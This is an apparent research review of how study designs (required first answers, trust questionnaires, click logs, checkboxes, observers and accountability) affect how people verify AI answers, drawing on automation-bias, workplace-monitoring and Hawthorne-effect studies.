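The experiment can't isolate the effect of the first answer, because the condition that required one also differed in other ways. In that condition, people saw the AI's advice and could answer again only when they disagreed with the AI. Kokje and colleagues also asked for confidence ratings only in that condition, after the second answer, and Li's results suggest this could have made people more cautious on later pairs. The figures for cases where the AI was wrong are also uncertain, because each person saw only three errors in each block of 40.

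In the other two experiments, people could request the AI's verdict or a similarity score without having to answer first. They requested the verdict for about 27% of pairs and then followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. Overall accuracy again stayed about the same.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people's opinions most when people read them before the reviews. If they had read the reviews first, the summary often didn't change their opinion. Fu and Hanaki cite a study by Yin and colleagues (2025) in which physicians made the best diagnoses when AI advice came after their own initial diagnosis. But in some experiments, people relied on AI advice about equally whether they saw it before or after giving a first answer.

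### A measuring device that is also a treatment

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes requiring people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation as a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that interrupts people before they accept AI output automatically. According to its summary of earlier work, such features reduce uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. However, in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing interventions did not reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

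Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's answer can therefore be part of the measurement in one study and the treatment in another. If a study of how often people accept wrong AI answers includes this step, it uses a procedure that other researchers use to reduce acceptance. The rate it finds may be lower than in ordinary use, where people often turn to an AI because they don't want to work out the answer themselves.

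The problem is especially serious when people are supposed to check facts. Suppose the woman checking the AI's answer about the drug trial first has to say how many patients took part. If she can open the source, she will probably look up the number and notice at once that the AI's is different, so the study has made her do the checking it was meant to observe. If she can't open the source, she has to guess, and a guess of 300 gives her little reason to doubt either 412 or 214.

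*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) counts part of this change as an advantage. It assumes that people can make their own prediction and look at the AI's recommendation before deciding. These assumptions exclude people who simply adopt the AI's answer or never look at it, and they let researchers compare the result with the best possible combination of what the person and the AI know. This is sensible for studying how well people combine two opinions, but a study of whether people check at all needs to include those who adopt the AI's answer without thinking.

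A required first answer could also distort a comparison between interfaces. Suppose a warning label is meant to keep people from accepting AI answers too quickly. If everyone in the study has already had to think about the question, the label may seem useless, even though it would help people who see the AI's answer straight away. Or the label might work in the study only because people have their own answer to compare with the AI's.

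### Asking about trust again and again

Researchers also ask people how much they trust the AI, sometimes repeatedly. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reviewed the 128 most-cited articles and found that 88 of them measured trust only once. A single question at the end of a study can't affect earlier behaviour unless people expect it, but questions between tasks can. People asked "How much do you trust this AI?" for the fifth time may start to suspect that it is unreliable. If they have said that they trust it, they may instead feel that they ought to act accordingly.

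In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events and let them use an AI's suggestions. Before and after each of four plans, people rated their confidence in themselves, in the AI's information and in working with the AI, for a total of 24 ratings. The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan, and people who relied on the AI often failed to notice. Frequent questions about confidence are evidently not enough to make everyone check carefully, even with a reminder that AI systems can make mistakes. People might have noticed even less without the questions, though. One of the studies randomly assigned people to receive advice, but everyone had to answer the confidence questions, so the researchers couldn't measure the effect of the questions themselves.

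A single search of arXiv found no experiment that tested whether repeated trust questions change how much people rely on AI, but one search is too little to conclude that none exists. Fu and Hanaki came close to such a test when they asked people about their beliefs after the task in their main experiment and before it in a later one. The move did not significantly change the beliefs that people reported. But people seem to have relied on ChatGPT less in the later experiment, since they relied on it more than on linguistic experts in the main experiment and less than on the experts in the later one. Fu and Hanaki suggest that people's views of AI detection had changed over time. Answering the questions first could also have made people more sceptical, and the two explanations can't be separated because the experiments differed in both when they were run and when the questions were asked.

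## Do logs, recordings and click-to-reveal displays change checking?

Researchers can also study checking without asking any questions, by recording what people do. They use the word "logging" for three different methods. Background recording uses software to store clicks, keystrokes or what is on the screen while people work as usual. A click-to-reveal display hides the evidence until someone clicks to open it, so each viewing is recorded as a click. In self-recording, people log their own steps, for example by ticking "source checked" after each AI answer.

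Background recording, click-to-reveal displays and checkboxes could each change checking in a different way. Recording adds nothing to the task, so it can only affect checking if people know about it and care. A click-to-reveal display makes it slightly more work to look at the evidence, whether or not people know about the log. A checkbox lists a step that the person might otherwise have skipped. The evidence on all three comes from studies of phones, workplaces, consumer choices and a simulated control room. None of these studies compares how people check an AI's answers with and without the log.

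### Phones that already kept a record

To measure the effect of a background recording, researchers need to know what people did before it started, but they usually have no record of this. In *Somebody's Watching Me*, Toth and Trifonova (2021) used an Android app that tracked phone use from installation and also read a log file already on the phone, which covered the time before. This let them compare how 25 people used their phones before and after learning of the tracking, over a total of two weeks.

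The average app session became shorter within the first seven days of tracking, with a similar pattern for messaging and social media apps. People did not detectably change how often they used their phones or apps. Toth and Trifonova call the effects weak and take this as support for tracking as a method. That seems fair, but the study had 25 people and no untracked group, so something else, such as a busy week at work, could have shortened the sessions.

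Many people would like to spend less time on social media, so a tracker may push them towards shorter sessions. But people may feel they ought to open more sources, so a log could push them to do more of it. The social media pattern is still a useful warning, because if a recording changed how long people spend on each source but not how many they open, a researcher who counted only opened sources would conclude that it had no effect.

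Some trials of AI-assisted programming ask developers to record their screens whether or not they may use AI for a task. Because every task is recorded, these trials can measure how AI affects developers who know they are being recorded, but not how the recording affects them. A developer may read the AI's code more carefully because someone might later watch her accept it. If so, the trial would make AI look slower than it is in ordinary use, and perhaps safer.

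### What monitoring does to people at work

Employers have recorded their staff electronically for decades, so there are far more studies of electronic monitoring than of verification. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an early version of an analysis they later enlarged. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*. The table gives the average correlation between being monitored and each outcome, with 95% intervals.

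| Outcome | 2020 analysis | 2022 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | .19 (.15 to .23) | .11 (.05 to .17) |
| Performance of all kinds | .05 (−.01 to .12) | −.01 (−.06 to .03) |
| Performance of assigned tasks | .11 (.03 to .19) | – |
| Quality of work | – | −.01 (−.12 to .10) |
| Quantity of work | – | −.01 (−.08 to .07) |

Both analyses found somewhat more stress among monitored people. If half of all workers counted as stressed, a correlation of .19 would mean that about 60% of monitored workers were stressed, compared with 40% of the others. Neither analysis found a reliable change in overall performance, although Ravid and colleagues found a small gain on assigned tasks.

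Quality of work is the outcome in the table closest to catching errors, and its average correlation with monitoring is almost exactly zero. But the interval is wide. Using the same conversion as for thinking aloud, it runs from a success rate 12 percentage points lower under monitoring to one 10 points higher. Siegel and colleagues also estimate that true effects on performance vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10, so in most workplaces the correlation could be anywhere between about −.2 and .2.

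They excluded studies that electronically monitored hand washing in hospitals, because hand washing is a single, well-defined behaviour and most work is not. This matters for checking because opening a source is also a single, well-defined behaviour. It may be more like hand washing than a year's performance in a call centre, so an average over whole jobs may be a poor guide to how monitoring affects it.

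People might react less to being recorded if they know why, but the evidence is too inconsistent to show that an explanation keeps their behaviour natural. Ravid and colleagues found better performance on assigned tasks when the monitoring served an administrative or safety purpose (.20), but not when employers gave no purpose (−.05, not distinguishable from zero). They concluded that organizations should explain why they monitor. Siegel and colleagues, who grouped purposes differently, found no effect distinguishable from zero either when people received no explanation (.03) or when the stated purpose was to maintain performance (−.04). Telling participants why a study records them is good practice anyway.

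The kind of recording may matter too. In the 2020 analysis, monitoring the person, for example by video or location, was associated with better performance on assigned tasks (.19), but monitoring the task, for example by typing speed, was not (.01). The two intervals overlap slightly, so this is only a reason to suspect that a webcam, which monitors the person, changes people's behavior more than a click log, which monitors the task.

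A log in a short study probably causes little stress. Siegel and colleagues found no relationship between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies (.00) but a modest one in field studies (.16). Their examples of laboratory tasks include putting wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, where nobody's job depends on the record. The field figure is harder to interpret because most field studies only compared monitored and unmonitored jobs, and many took place in call centres, which might be stressful even without monitoring.

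Stress was also higher when the monitoring system gave people feedback (.27) than when it did not (−.02). A silent log of opened sources is therefore a different measurement tool from an on-screen counter such as "3 of 10 sources opened", which shows people what the researcher is measuring and how they are doing.

The effect of workplace logging on checking may depend most on what the software counts. Suppose an employer records how many AI-drafted reports each person approves in an hour. Opening a source takes time and adds nothing to the count, so people who worry about their count have a reason to check less. If the employer recorded opened sources instead, people would have a reason to open more of them, though not necessarily to read them.

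### A small price for looking

Background recording shows that a source was open on the screen, but not which line the person looked at. Psychologists who study decisions dealt with a similar problem by hiding the information. In Mouselab, a computer program for tracing choices, people see a grid of closed boxes. If they are choosing an apartment, one row might contain the rents and another the distances to work. They move the pointer over a box to read it, and the program records which boxes they open, in what order and for how long.

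With the whole grid in view, her eyes could jump between two rents in a fraction of a second, but in Mouselab she has to move the pointer each time. Researchers compared Mouselab with an eye tracker on choices between apartments and between gambles. People using Mouselab took longer to gather information and searched more systematically. The two methods gave significantly different results on ten measures, including what people chose, so a display meant only to record the search apparently changed the decision as well.

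This also affects the judgement study in which thinking aloud changed only people's speed, because a computer tracked the other group's searches. The two groups searched alike, but that does not show that either searched as people would without thinking aloud or being tracked.

A simple calculation shows why a small cost could matter so much. Suppose a person looks at a source only when she expects to save more time than she spends. Let p be her estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, L the time that a missed error would cost her later, and c the time it takes to look. If looking always reveals the error, she looks when

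p × L > c, or p > c / L

If a missed error would cost her five minutes, the threshold depends on where the evidence is:

| Where the evidence is (invented figures) | Time to look | She looks if she thinks the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|
| In a passage beside the answer | 3 s | 1% |
| Behind a click, in a short document | 15 s | 5% |
| Behind a link, in a long report | 90 s | 30% |

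Someone who thinks that 4% of the answers are wrong would check every answer in the first case and none in the second. She expects so few errors that a difference of twelve seconds is enough to stop her checking. Real people don't calculate like this and would not switch so abruptly, but the example suggests that hiding the evidence reduces checking most when the AI seems reliable, which is also when overreliance is most likely. Some phone apps deliberately use the same principle by adding a pause before social media opens. Their users open social media less often over time, though they also become more likely to continue through the pause. These users had also chosen to be slowed down.

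Hiding evidence behind a click may also lead people to rely on memory, because a second look takes as much effort as the first. In the drug-trial example, a checker with both texts in view can compare 214 with 412 digit by digit. If the source closes when she returns to the answer, she has to remember the number, and 214 is easy to confuse with 412.

On the other hand, a closed box labelled "evidence" can encourage people to look, because they can infer that the researchers expect them to open it and because opening it gives them something to do. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, most people opened both hidden documents for every claim. Hiding the evidence may therefore replace casual glances with fewer but more deliberate looks, or it may increase looking overall. Separating these effects would require a comparison with the same documents in plain view.

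A click-to-reveal display adds effort to checking only if the ordinary tool would show the evidence without a click. Many AI systems already put their sources behind links, and a study that does the same adds no effort. It may make checking easier than usual if its link opens a short extract in the same window and the real one leads to a forty-page report.

Eye trackers let researchers leave the evidence in view, but people usually know the device is following their gaze. In experiments without AI, people wearing an eye tracker avoided looking at things they might be embarrassed to be caught looking at. The effect faded within minutes and returned when something drew attention to the device. In a verification study, people might instead look dutifully at the source for the first few answers, then do so again if recalibrating the tracker reminds them of it.

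### Counting clicks as checks

Researchers who study automation have used hidden displays to measure checking directly. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid usually raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Each stayed hidden until a student clicked on it and disappeared again after ten seconds.

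Bahner and colleagues identified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and measured what share of them each student opened before ordering the repair. The average was 60% over the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly. The aid misdiagnosed the fourteenth and last fault, and 74% of the 23 students followed it (a 24th had been excluded for not following instructions). All of them had heard in advance that the aid could fail.

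The clicks predicted who would catch the wrong diagnosis, so in this respect the click score reflected how carefully people checked. On the first nine faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later followed it.

But about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest two ways this can happen. People may notice that the readings contradict the aid but trust it anyway, or they may look at the readings without taking them in. A click log records both as complete checking. People who notice the contradiction need a reason to doubt the aid, while people who miss it need a display that makes the contradiction hard to overlook.

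A second click measure did less well. Bahner and colleagues also counted how often students opened readings while the aid reported no fault, when the only reason to look was that the aid might have missed something. Students who had experienced such misses in training opened about 19 readings a minute, and those who had only been told that failures could occur opened about 14. The first time the aid missed a fault in the main session, 18% of the first group and 80% of the second failed to notice in time. But the students who noticed had not clicked detectably more often beforehand than those who failed to notice. With 23 students, this comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Still, a click count can differ between two groups without showing which individuals in them are careful.

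The display also affects the number of clicks. Because each reading disappears after ten seconds, a student who wants to keep one gauge in view for a minute has to click six times, while a student who remembers the value clicks once. The first student looks more careful in the log, though both may know the reading equally well.

The more serious problem is that the display may cause some of the carelessness it records. Manzey and colleagues predicted that people would be more complacent when verifying the aid took more effort. If they are right, hiding the readings makes students check less than operators who have every gauge in view. Hiding the readings can't be the main influence, because only 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis in a related study that Manzey and colleagues describe, which used the same kind of task. A comparison between two training methods may still be valid,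 since both groups face the same display. But the 74% figure comes from people who had to make a small effort for each look, and applying it to people who check an AI's answer with the source open beside it would be risky.

### Ticking a box

People who record their own steps have to think about them, but a background log or hidden display doesn't require this. Runyan, Steenbergh and colleagues (2013), in *A Smartphone Ecological Momentary Assessment/Intervention "App" for Collecting Real-Time Data*, had first-semester college students use an app to log how they spent their time. About 80% said the app made them more aware of it. The title describes the app as both an assessment and an intervention, and requiring people to give a first answer can also serve both purposes.

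Screen-time trackers seem to make people better informed about their phone use without reliably reducing it. A reminder might work better for checking AI output, because opening a source takes one click, while using a phone less means resisting a habit. Experiments on personal goals, such as healthier eating, have also generally found that people do better when researchers prompt them to monitor their progress, particularly if they write it down.

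Suppose each AI answer in a study comes with a box labelled "source checked". The woman checking the drug-trial answer may not have thought of opening the source until she saw the box. She now knows that checking the source is part of the task and that an empty box will look like an omission. Ticking it without opening the source would be a small lie, and some people will open the source to avoid telling it. The box could affect her checking from the first answer if she sees it before giving her verdict, or from the second if it appears afterwards.

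The box could also narrow her checking. Once she has opened the source and ticked the box, she may feel that she has finished checking, even if the answer contradicts its own opening sentence or the source is unreliable. A longer checklist would cover more kinds of error, but it would also teach people more about how to check. An open question such as "What did you do before deciding?" suggests fewer steps, but people who are asked it after every answer will soon realize that they are expected to have done something.

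People who record the same thing many times may also become careless about recording it. Someone may tick a box for the first answer after comparing the number with its source, but tick it for the tenth just to move on. Researchers can find some of the false ticks by comparing them with a background log of opened sources. If the ticks match the log at first but later stop matching it, people have probably started ticking the box without checking. This comparison cannot show whether the box increased checking in the first place, because people without a box leave no ticks to compare.

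Self-recording may also affect later reports. At the end of the semester, Runyan and colleagues asked students how much time they had wasted. Among students who had used the app, the answers predicted grades about as well as high-school grades or admission test scores did, but in the control group the answers were unrelated to grades. Logging may have given students a more accurate picture of how they spent their time. Similarly, people who have ticked boxes all afternoon may later report their checking unusually accurately, and a researcher could then overestimate how well people normally know whether they checked.

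## Do people check more carefully when someone can see or judge them?

A moderator on a video call sees a participant accept a wrong answer and can ask her why, whereas a click log may go unread. With a moderator, the participant has company, is watched and may have to explain her work. Accountability is psychologists' term for expecting to have to explain yourself. In experiments with automated advice, it reduced errors among students but made no reliable difference among professional pilots. In two newer experiments with AI advice, people followed the AI less when they knew someone would see how often they followed it, but they got no better at choosing when to follow it.

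### Answering for errors in a simulated cockpit

The older direct test is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), which used a simulated flight task. Skitka describes a version of this task in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. Students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could check its advice by looking at another part of the screen.

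Many of the students who had the aid missed its errors. In the report's experiment, the aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 among students who worked without it. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. They did so even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

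Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that making students answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced both kinds of error. These students would have to account for the result if they followed bad advice, whereas a student who had to answer only for her speed would have a reason to skip checking the gauges.

Fewer errors don't show exactly how the checking changed. In the version Skitka's report describes, the gauges stayed in view, and the software recorded how students responded but not where they looked. The recordings therefore couldn't show whether a student never looked at a gauge or looked and believed the aid anyway. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that both kinds of mistake contributed when people followed wrong advice.

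In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched simulated combat scenes with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid unless they were held accountable.

Professionals may react less to being held accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline-style accountability on pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits and found that it did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, regardless of the instructions they had received. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The researchers' instructions may have added little because pilots already answer for their mistakes at work. The same could be true of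 auditors or doctors who check AI output as part of their job.

When explaining their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. So expecting to explain a decision doesn't make the explanation accurate, which is a problem for studies that rely on retrospective reports.

A researcher's presence may explain part of the effect on students. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that a researcher acted as an authority figure in the earlier experiments. Wilkins removed the researcher and had 40 people play a game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared with the partner and in their scores, but not reliably in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The game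 did not involve finding errors, and believing that nobody was collecting data could have changed behaviour by itself.

### Being responsible and having to explain

The closest test of similar instructions with an AI system comes from hiring. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to select job applicants using an AI-based dashboard. Some read only general information about the system, some also read that it could make errors, and others also read that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to verify the recommendations more intensively, but the reminder of responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. People who verified more also chose more suitable applicants.

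This doesn't necessarily contradict the flight experiments. Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, a readiness to explain oneself to others. Reminding people of an obligation may not make them expect questions about it. The result also complicates verification studies, because many of them tell participants that the AI can make mistakes, and that warning may increase checking more than a reminder of responsibility would.

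Raising the stakes doesn't reliably make people check more carefully either. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that pressure could make people's reliance on AI advice more or less appropriate, depending on the conditions. Its experiments varied the stakes but didn't vary who was watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly treats accountability as one of several factors that seem to affect overreliance, along with the task and the interface.

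### Hiding how much one uses the AI

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) reports a July 2025 experiment in which 450 freelancers hired on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, each categorized 50 blurred images. For each image, a worker chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and then saw an AI's recommendation. If the two differed, she could switch to the AI's choice or keep her own. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

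An HR specialist would then score the workers, and about 30% would get a second job at double the pay. Every worker knew the specialist would see their final accuracy. The randomly chosen treatment groups also knew the specialist would see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All of them had read that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be if they repeated the task with the same AI.

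A companion experiment is closer to a research session. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave the same kind of task to 220 people from a paid research panel. Everyone then joined a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on whether one randomly chosen answer was correct. Half also knew that the researcher would review their AI use on the call and compare it with the average. The review had no other consequences.

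| | Freelancers, HR specialist | Research panel, video call |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer, AI use private | 55.3% | 46.8% |
| Change when AI use was visible | Not reliable | Not reliable |
| Switched to the AI's answer, private → visible | 30.5% → 26.2% | 44.0% → 39.5% |
| Final accuracy, private → visible | 79.1% → 76.4% | 80.9% → 78.2% |

People in both experiments switched less often when someone would see them do it, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. The prospect of a short call with a stranger had about the same effect as the prospect of losing paid work.

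According to the published averages, the freelancers did not turn down mostly bad recommendations, as they would have if they had become more discerning. In the private group, workers made 30.5 switches per hundred images and raised their accuracy by 23.8 points, a net gain of about 0.78 correct answers per switch. When AI use was visible, workers made 4.3 fewer switches per hundred images and gained 3.5 points less from the AI, a loss of about 0.81 correct answers per switch given up. The switches they gave up would therefore have raised accuracy about as much as the average switch. Almog reached the same conclusion with a simulation, in which cancelling 14% of the private group's switches at random produced almost exactly the gain that workers achieved when their AI use was visible.

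This is why lower reliance isn't the same as better checking. Someone who rejects 14% of an AI's recommendations at random will also reject about 14% of its wrong ones. If a study measured only how often people accepted wrong answers, this would look like less overreliance, even though nobody had checked more carefully. In signal detection terms, the workers' criterion shifted against the AI, with no sign of better sensitivity, which is the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

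The workers spent about two seconds longer on their first choice when their AI use was visible, but the increase was only weakly significant. Their first choices were no more accurate, and they spent no longer considering the AI's recommendation.

The experiments are limited because people could check the AI's advice only by looking at the blurred picture again, with no source to consult. No freelancer was as accurate as the AI before seeing its advice, so rejecting that advice tended to lower their accuracy. If an AI made more mistakes, or if people could look up the answer, the same reluctance might improve accuracy. Both groups of freelancers also expected the HR specialist to judge their accuracy, so the experiment shows the effect of letting an evaluator see more, rather than the effect of having an evaluator at all.

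The workers may have worried that using AI would make them seem to lack confidence in their own judgement. After the task, Almog let them choose a sentence for their public feedback that praised their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Only 11.9% of the private group chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of workers who expected the feedback to mention their AI use as well. But the instructions had told the second group that heavy AI use might concern future employers, which could have caused that worry.

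The fear had some basis. When returning workers scored each other's profiles, three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a profile's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. The workers penalised AI use even though their pay depended on favouring whoever would be most accurate.

It is less clear who reacts most. In the video-call experiment, the effect appeared mainly among non-white participants, but that analysis was exploratory and the sample was small. The larger experiment with freelancers found no such difference.

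### What the audience seems to want

Accountability made students check a flight aid more carefully but made freelancers ignore good advice. This difference probably depends partly on whether people think they know what their audience wants to see.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on how people think when they expect to justify their judgements. They concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know the audience's views, and when the audience cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgement. If people know the audience's views, it is easier to adopt them. Wilkins describes an experiment by Tetlock (1983) in which people who expected to defend their position to someone who disagreed either thought about it in a more complex way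 or moved towards the other person's view.

In another of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify themselves gave less weight to the information they had received first. When people check AI output, the AI's answer is often the first thing they read, so accountability might reduce its influence on them. That is a guess, because the experiment concerned judgements about evidence from people and included no automated advice.

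The freelancers had read that only accuracy counted, but they behaved as if the specialist would also dislike heavy use of AI. One treatment group also learned that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform. Almog had expected this to calm them, but it made no difference. Some said it raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

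Participants in a verification study can make a similar guess. A participant who sees ten AI answers, each with a source button, and a researcher taking notes will probably suspect that some answers are wrong and that she is supposed to find them. She might read more closely or just flag more answers. Psychologists call this a demand effect, meaning that people respond to what they think is expected of them in an experiment.

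Demand effects may not be large. Almog cites de Quidt and colleagues (2018), who found only modest ones in typical online experiments, but a video call gives people more to react to than an online form. Almog distinguishes working out what an experiment is about from feeling pressure to please the experimenter, and treats that pressure as part of what the video-call experiment was meant to study. For researchers who want to know how people check when they are alone, the same pressure is a source of bias.

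### Company on easy and hard tasks

People may react to the presence of others even when they aren't worried about being judged. Bond and Titus (1983), in *Social Facilitation*, pooled 241 studies that compared people working alone with people working with others present. Having others present made people faster on simple tasks, but slower and less accurate on complex ones. Any gain in accuracy on simple tasks was slight and could be due to researchers not publishing null results. The effects were small and depended little on how much reason people had to fear being judged.

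Checking AI output includes both simple and harder tasks. Comparing 412 with 214 is simple once the source is open. Noticing that the trial tested a different drug from the one in the answer, or that paragraph six contradicts paragraph one, takes more thought. An observer could therefore speed up the simple checks but make people worse at the harder ones, particularly if they feel self-conscious, as a few of Choi and Arguello's searchers did. A study that seeded only wrong numbers would miss that harm. This prediction is extrapolated from tasks without AI, and researchers could test it by seeding both kinds of error and analysing them separately.

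### Look-ups that feel like cheating

Observation can also stop people from doing something useful because it looks bad. Looking up answers during a test may be an example. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) found that people scored higher on ability tests, on average, when nobody supervised them. The difference was smaller on tests whose answers are hard to find online, which suggests that unsupervised people were looking things up.

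Looking things up is often the best way to check an AI's answer, but a study participant may not know whether it is allowed or counts as cheating, as it would on a test. If the researcher has provided a source button, the participant can safely assume that she may press it. At home she would also open a new tab and search for a drug trial herself, but in a study she may wonder whether that would spoil it, and a watching moderator makes it awkward to find out by trying.

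The parallel is limited because test-takers usually know that look-ups are forbidden and often have something to gain from a high score, which gives them a motive to hide any look-ups. The meta-analysis also compared scores, which can differ for other reasons, such as nerves in front of a supervisor. It doesn't show that supervised people avoid look-ups when the rules allow them. Researchers can probably remove much of the problem by telling participants that they may use any website, though this might also encourage searches they wouldn't otherwise have made.

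Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, told some paid online workers that a human would judge their output and others that an AI would. Workers were more likely to use outside tools, including language models, when they expected the AI to judge them. A human judge seems to discourage some outside help, perhaps because people care less about an AI's judgment or doubt that it would detect the tools. But the experiment had no group without a judge, and workers may have used the tools to produce their work instead of checking it.

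If the same thing happens in verification studies, whether being observed increases or reduces checking depends on where the evidence is. A moderator might make people open the sources that the study provides but discourage them from searching elsewhere. A researcher who logs only clicks on the source buttons would then see more checking and miss the drop in independent searches.

### A moderator and a microphone

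In a moderated think-aloud session, participants speak aloud while someone watches. Most comparisons with silent work can't separate the effects of speaking and being watched on checking, because the silent participants also work alone. The gaps described earlier between the think-aloud sessions and the online studies of Kim and colleagues and of Kaufman and colleagues have this problem. People who want to look careful in front of a moderator might open many more sources without clearly rejecting more wrong answers, as Kim's participants did.

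To separate speech from the audience, a study needs four groups, with random assignment to each:

| Detection rate (invented figures) | Alone | Moderator watching |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 50% | 62% |
| Thinking aloud | 53% | 68% |

A researcher who compared only the usual two groups, silent people working alone and people thinking aloud with a moderator, would attribute the whole 18-point difference to thinking aloud. In this example, the moderator's presence adds 12 points for silent people, speech adds three for people working alone, and combining the two adds another three. That extra gain would make sense, because a moderator sees only a silent person's clicks and verdict, but also hears whether a person thinking aloud has any reason for her verdict. The researcher would need to make the same comparisons for false alarms, in case the moderator only makes people more suspicious.

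If there is only enough money for two groups, the most informative design is to have the same moderator watch both and ask only one to think aloud. Comparing the groups then shows how thinking aloud affects checking when someone is watching, but not the effect of being watched.

The hardest group to create is the one that thinks aloud alone, since people who speak into a recorder usually expect somebody to listen later. The researchers could have software check that participants keep talking and then delete the audio, and could truthfully tell them that nobody will hear it. They would lose that group's transcripts, but they need only its verdicts and clicks. In Ali and Peebles's small graph experiment, the experimenter's presence made little difference to people thinking aloud. That is slightly reassuring about moderators, but the participants had no AI answer they could simply accept.

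## Do people check differently in the laboratory and at work?

Participants still know they are in a study even if the researcher sends the moderator away and deletes the audio. To find out how people check when they don't know they are being studied, researchers have to observe them secretly at work, and then observe the same work openly. Medical researchers have made this comparison many times. None of the hospital studies below involved AI output, but some of the tasks are much like checking it.

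### When staff learn that someone is watching

Medical researchers usually call the observer effect the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1933, output there rose among a group of workers whom managers supervised closely as part of a research programme. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to measure such an effect, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve of the 19 found a statistically significant effect of some kind.

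Eight of the studies compared people who were observed, or knew about the study, with people who were not or did not. Their pooled odds ratio was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.41. If half of all people would take some step when unobserved, an odds ratio of 1.21 means that about 55% would take it when observed. But about 82% of the variation between these eight results reflected real differences instead of chance, and McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is "no single Hawthorne effect". The individual studies are more useful than the average:

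| Who | Outcome | Unobserved or unaware | Observed or aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care staff | Used hand rub when they should have | 29% | 45% |
| Ten paediatricians | Prescribed antibiotics for viral infections, which they don't treat | 46% | 17% |
| Obstetricians | Estimated a baby's weight to within 10% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Academic peer reviewers | Quality of their reviews | – | No detectable difference |

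The intensive care staff and paediatricians presumably knew what they should do but often didn't do it, so an observer gave them a reason to do it. The obstetricians and peer reviewers had to make good judgements, and knowing about the study didn't detectably help them. Peer review is the closest of these tasks to checking AI output, because reviewers look for faults in someone else's text. The peer review study was also a randomized trial, in which 149 reviewers knew about the study and 316 did not.

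If this pattern holds for AI output, an observer would make people open more sources without making them much better at judging what they find. But four studies picked out of 19 can't establish a rule, and the review also includes an exception, in which general practitioners who went through case reviews with researchers prescribed antibiotics about as often as their colleagues.

### Clean hands in the hallway

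Hospitals send auditors to count how often staff clean their hands. Srigley, Gardam and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, measured how the auditors' presence affected the count. For eight months, an electronic system recorded every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units and tracked where the auditors were.

Staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for each dispenser out of sight at the same time. The rate at the visible dispensers had been 1.50 in the few minutes before the audit, so the auditors had not simply arrived at a busy time. Inside patient rooms, where auditors rarely went, use did not change significantly.

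According to EHS Today's *Hand hygiene greatly improves when auditors are present*, the staff knew that researchers would use the system's data, but not what questions they were studying. The electronic log was always running, yet the hand hygiene rate still more than doubled when an auditor was visible. This is some reason to expect that people would react less to a background log of their clicks than to a moderator. The log may still have had an effect, which the researchers couldn't measure because they had no period without it.

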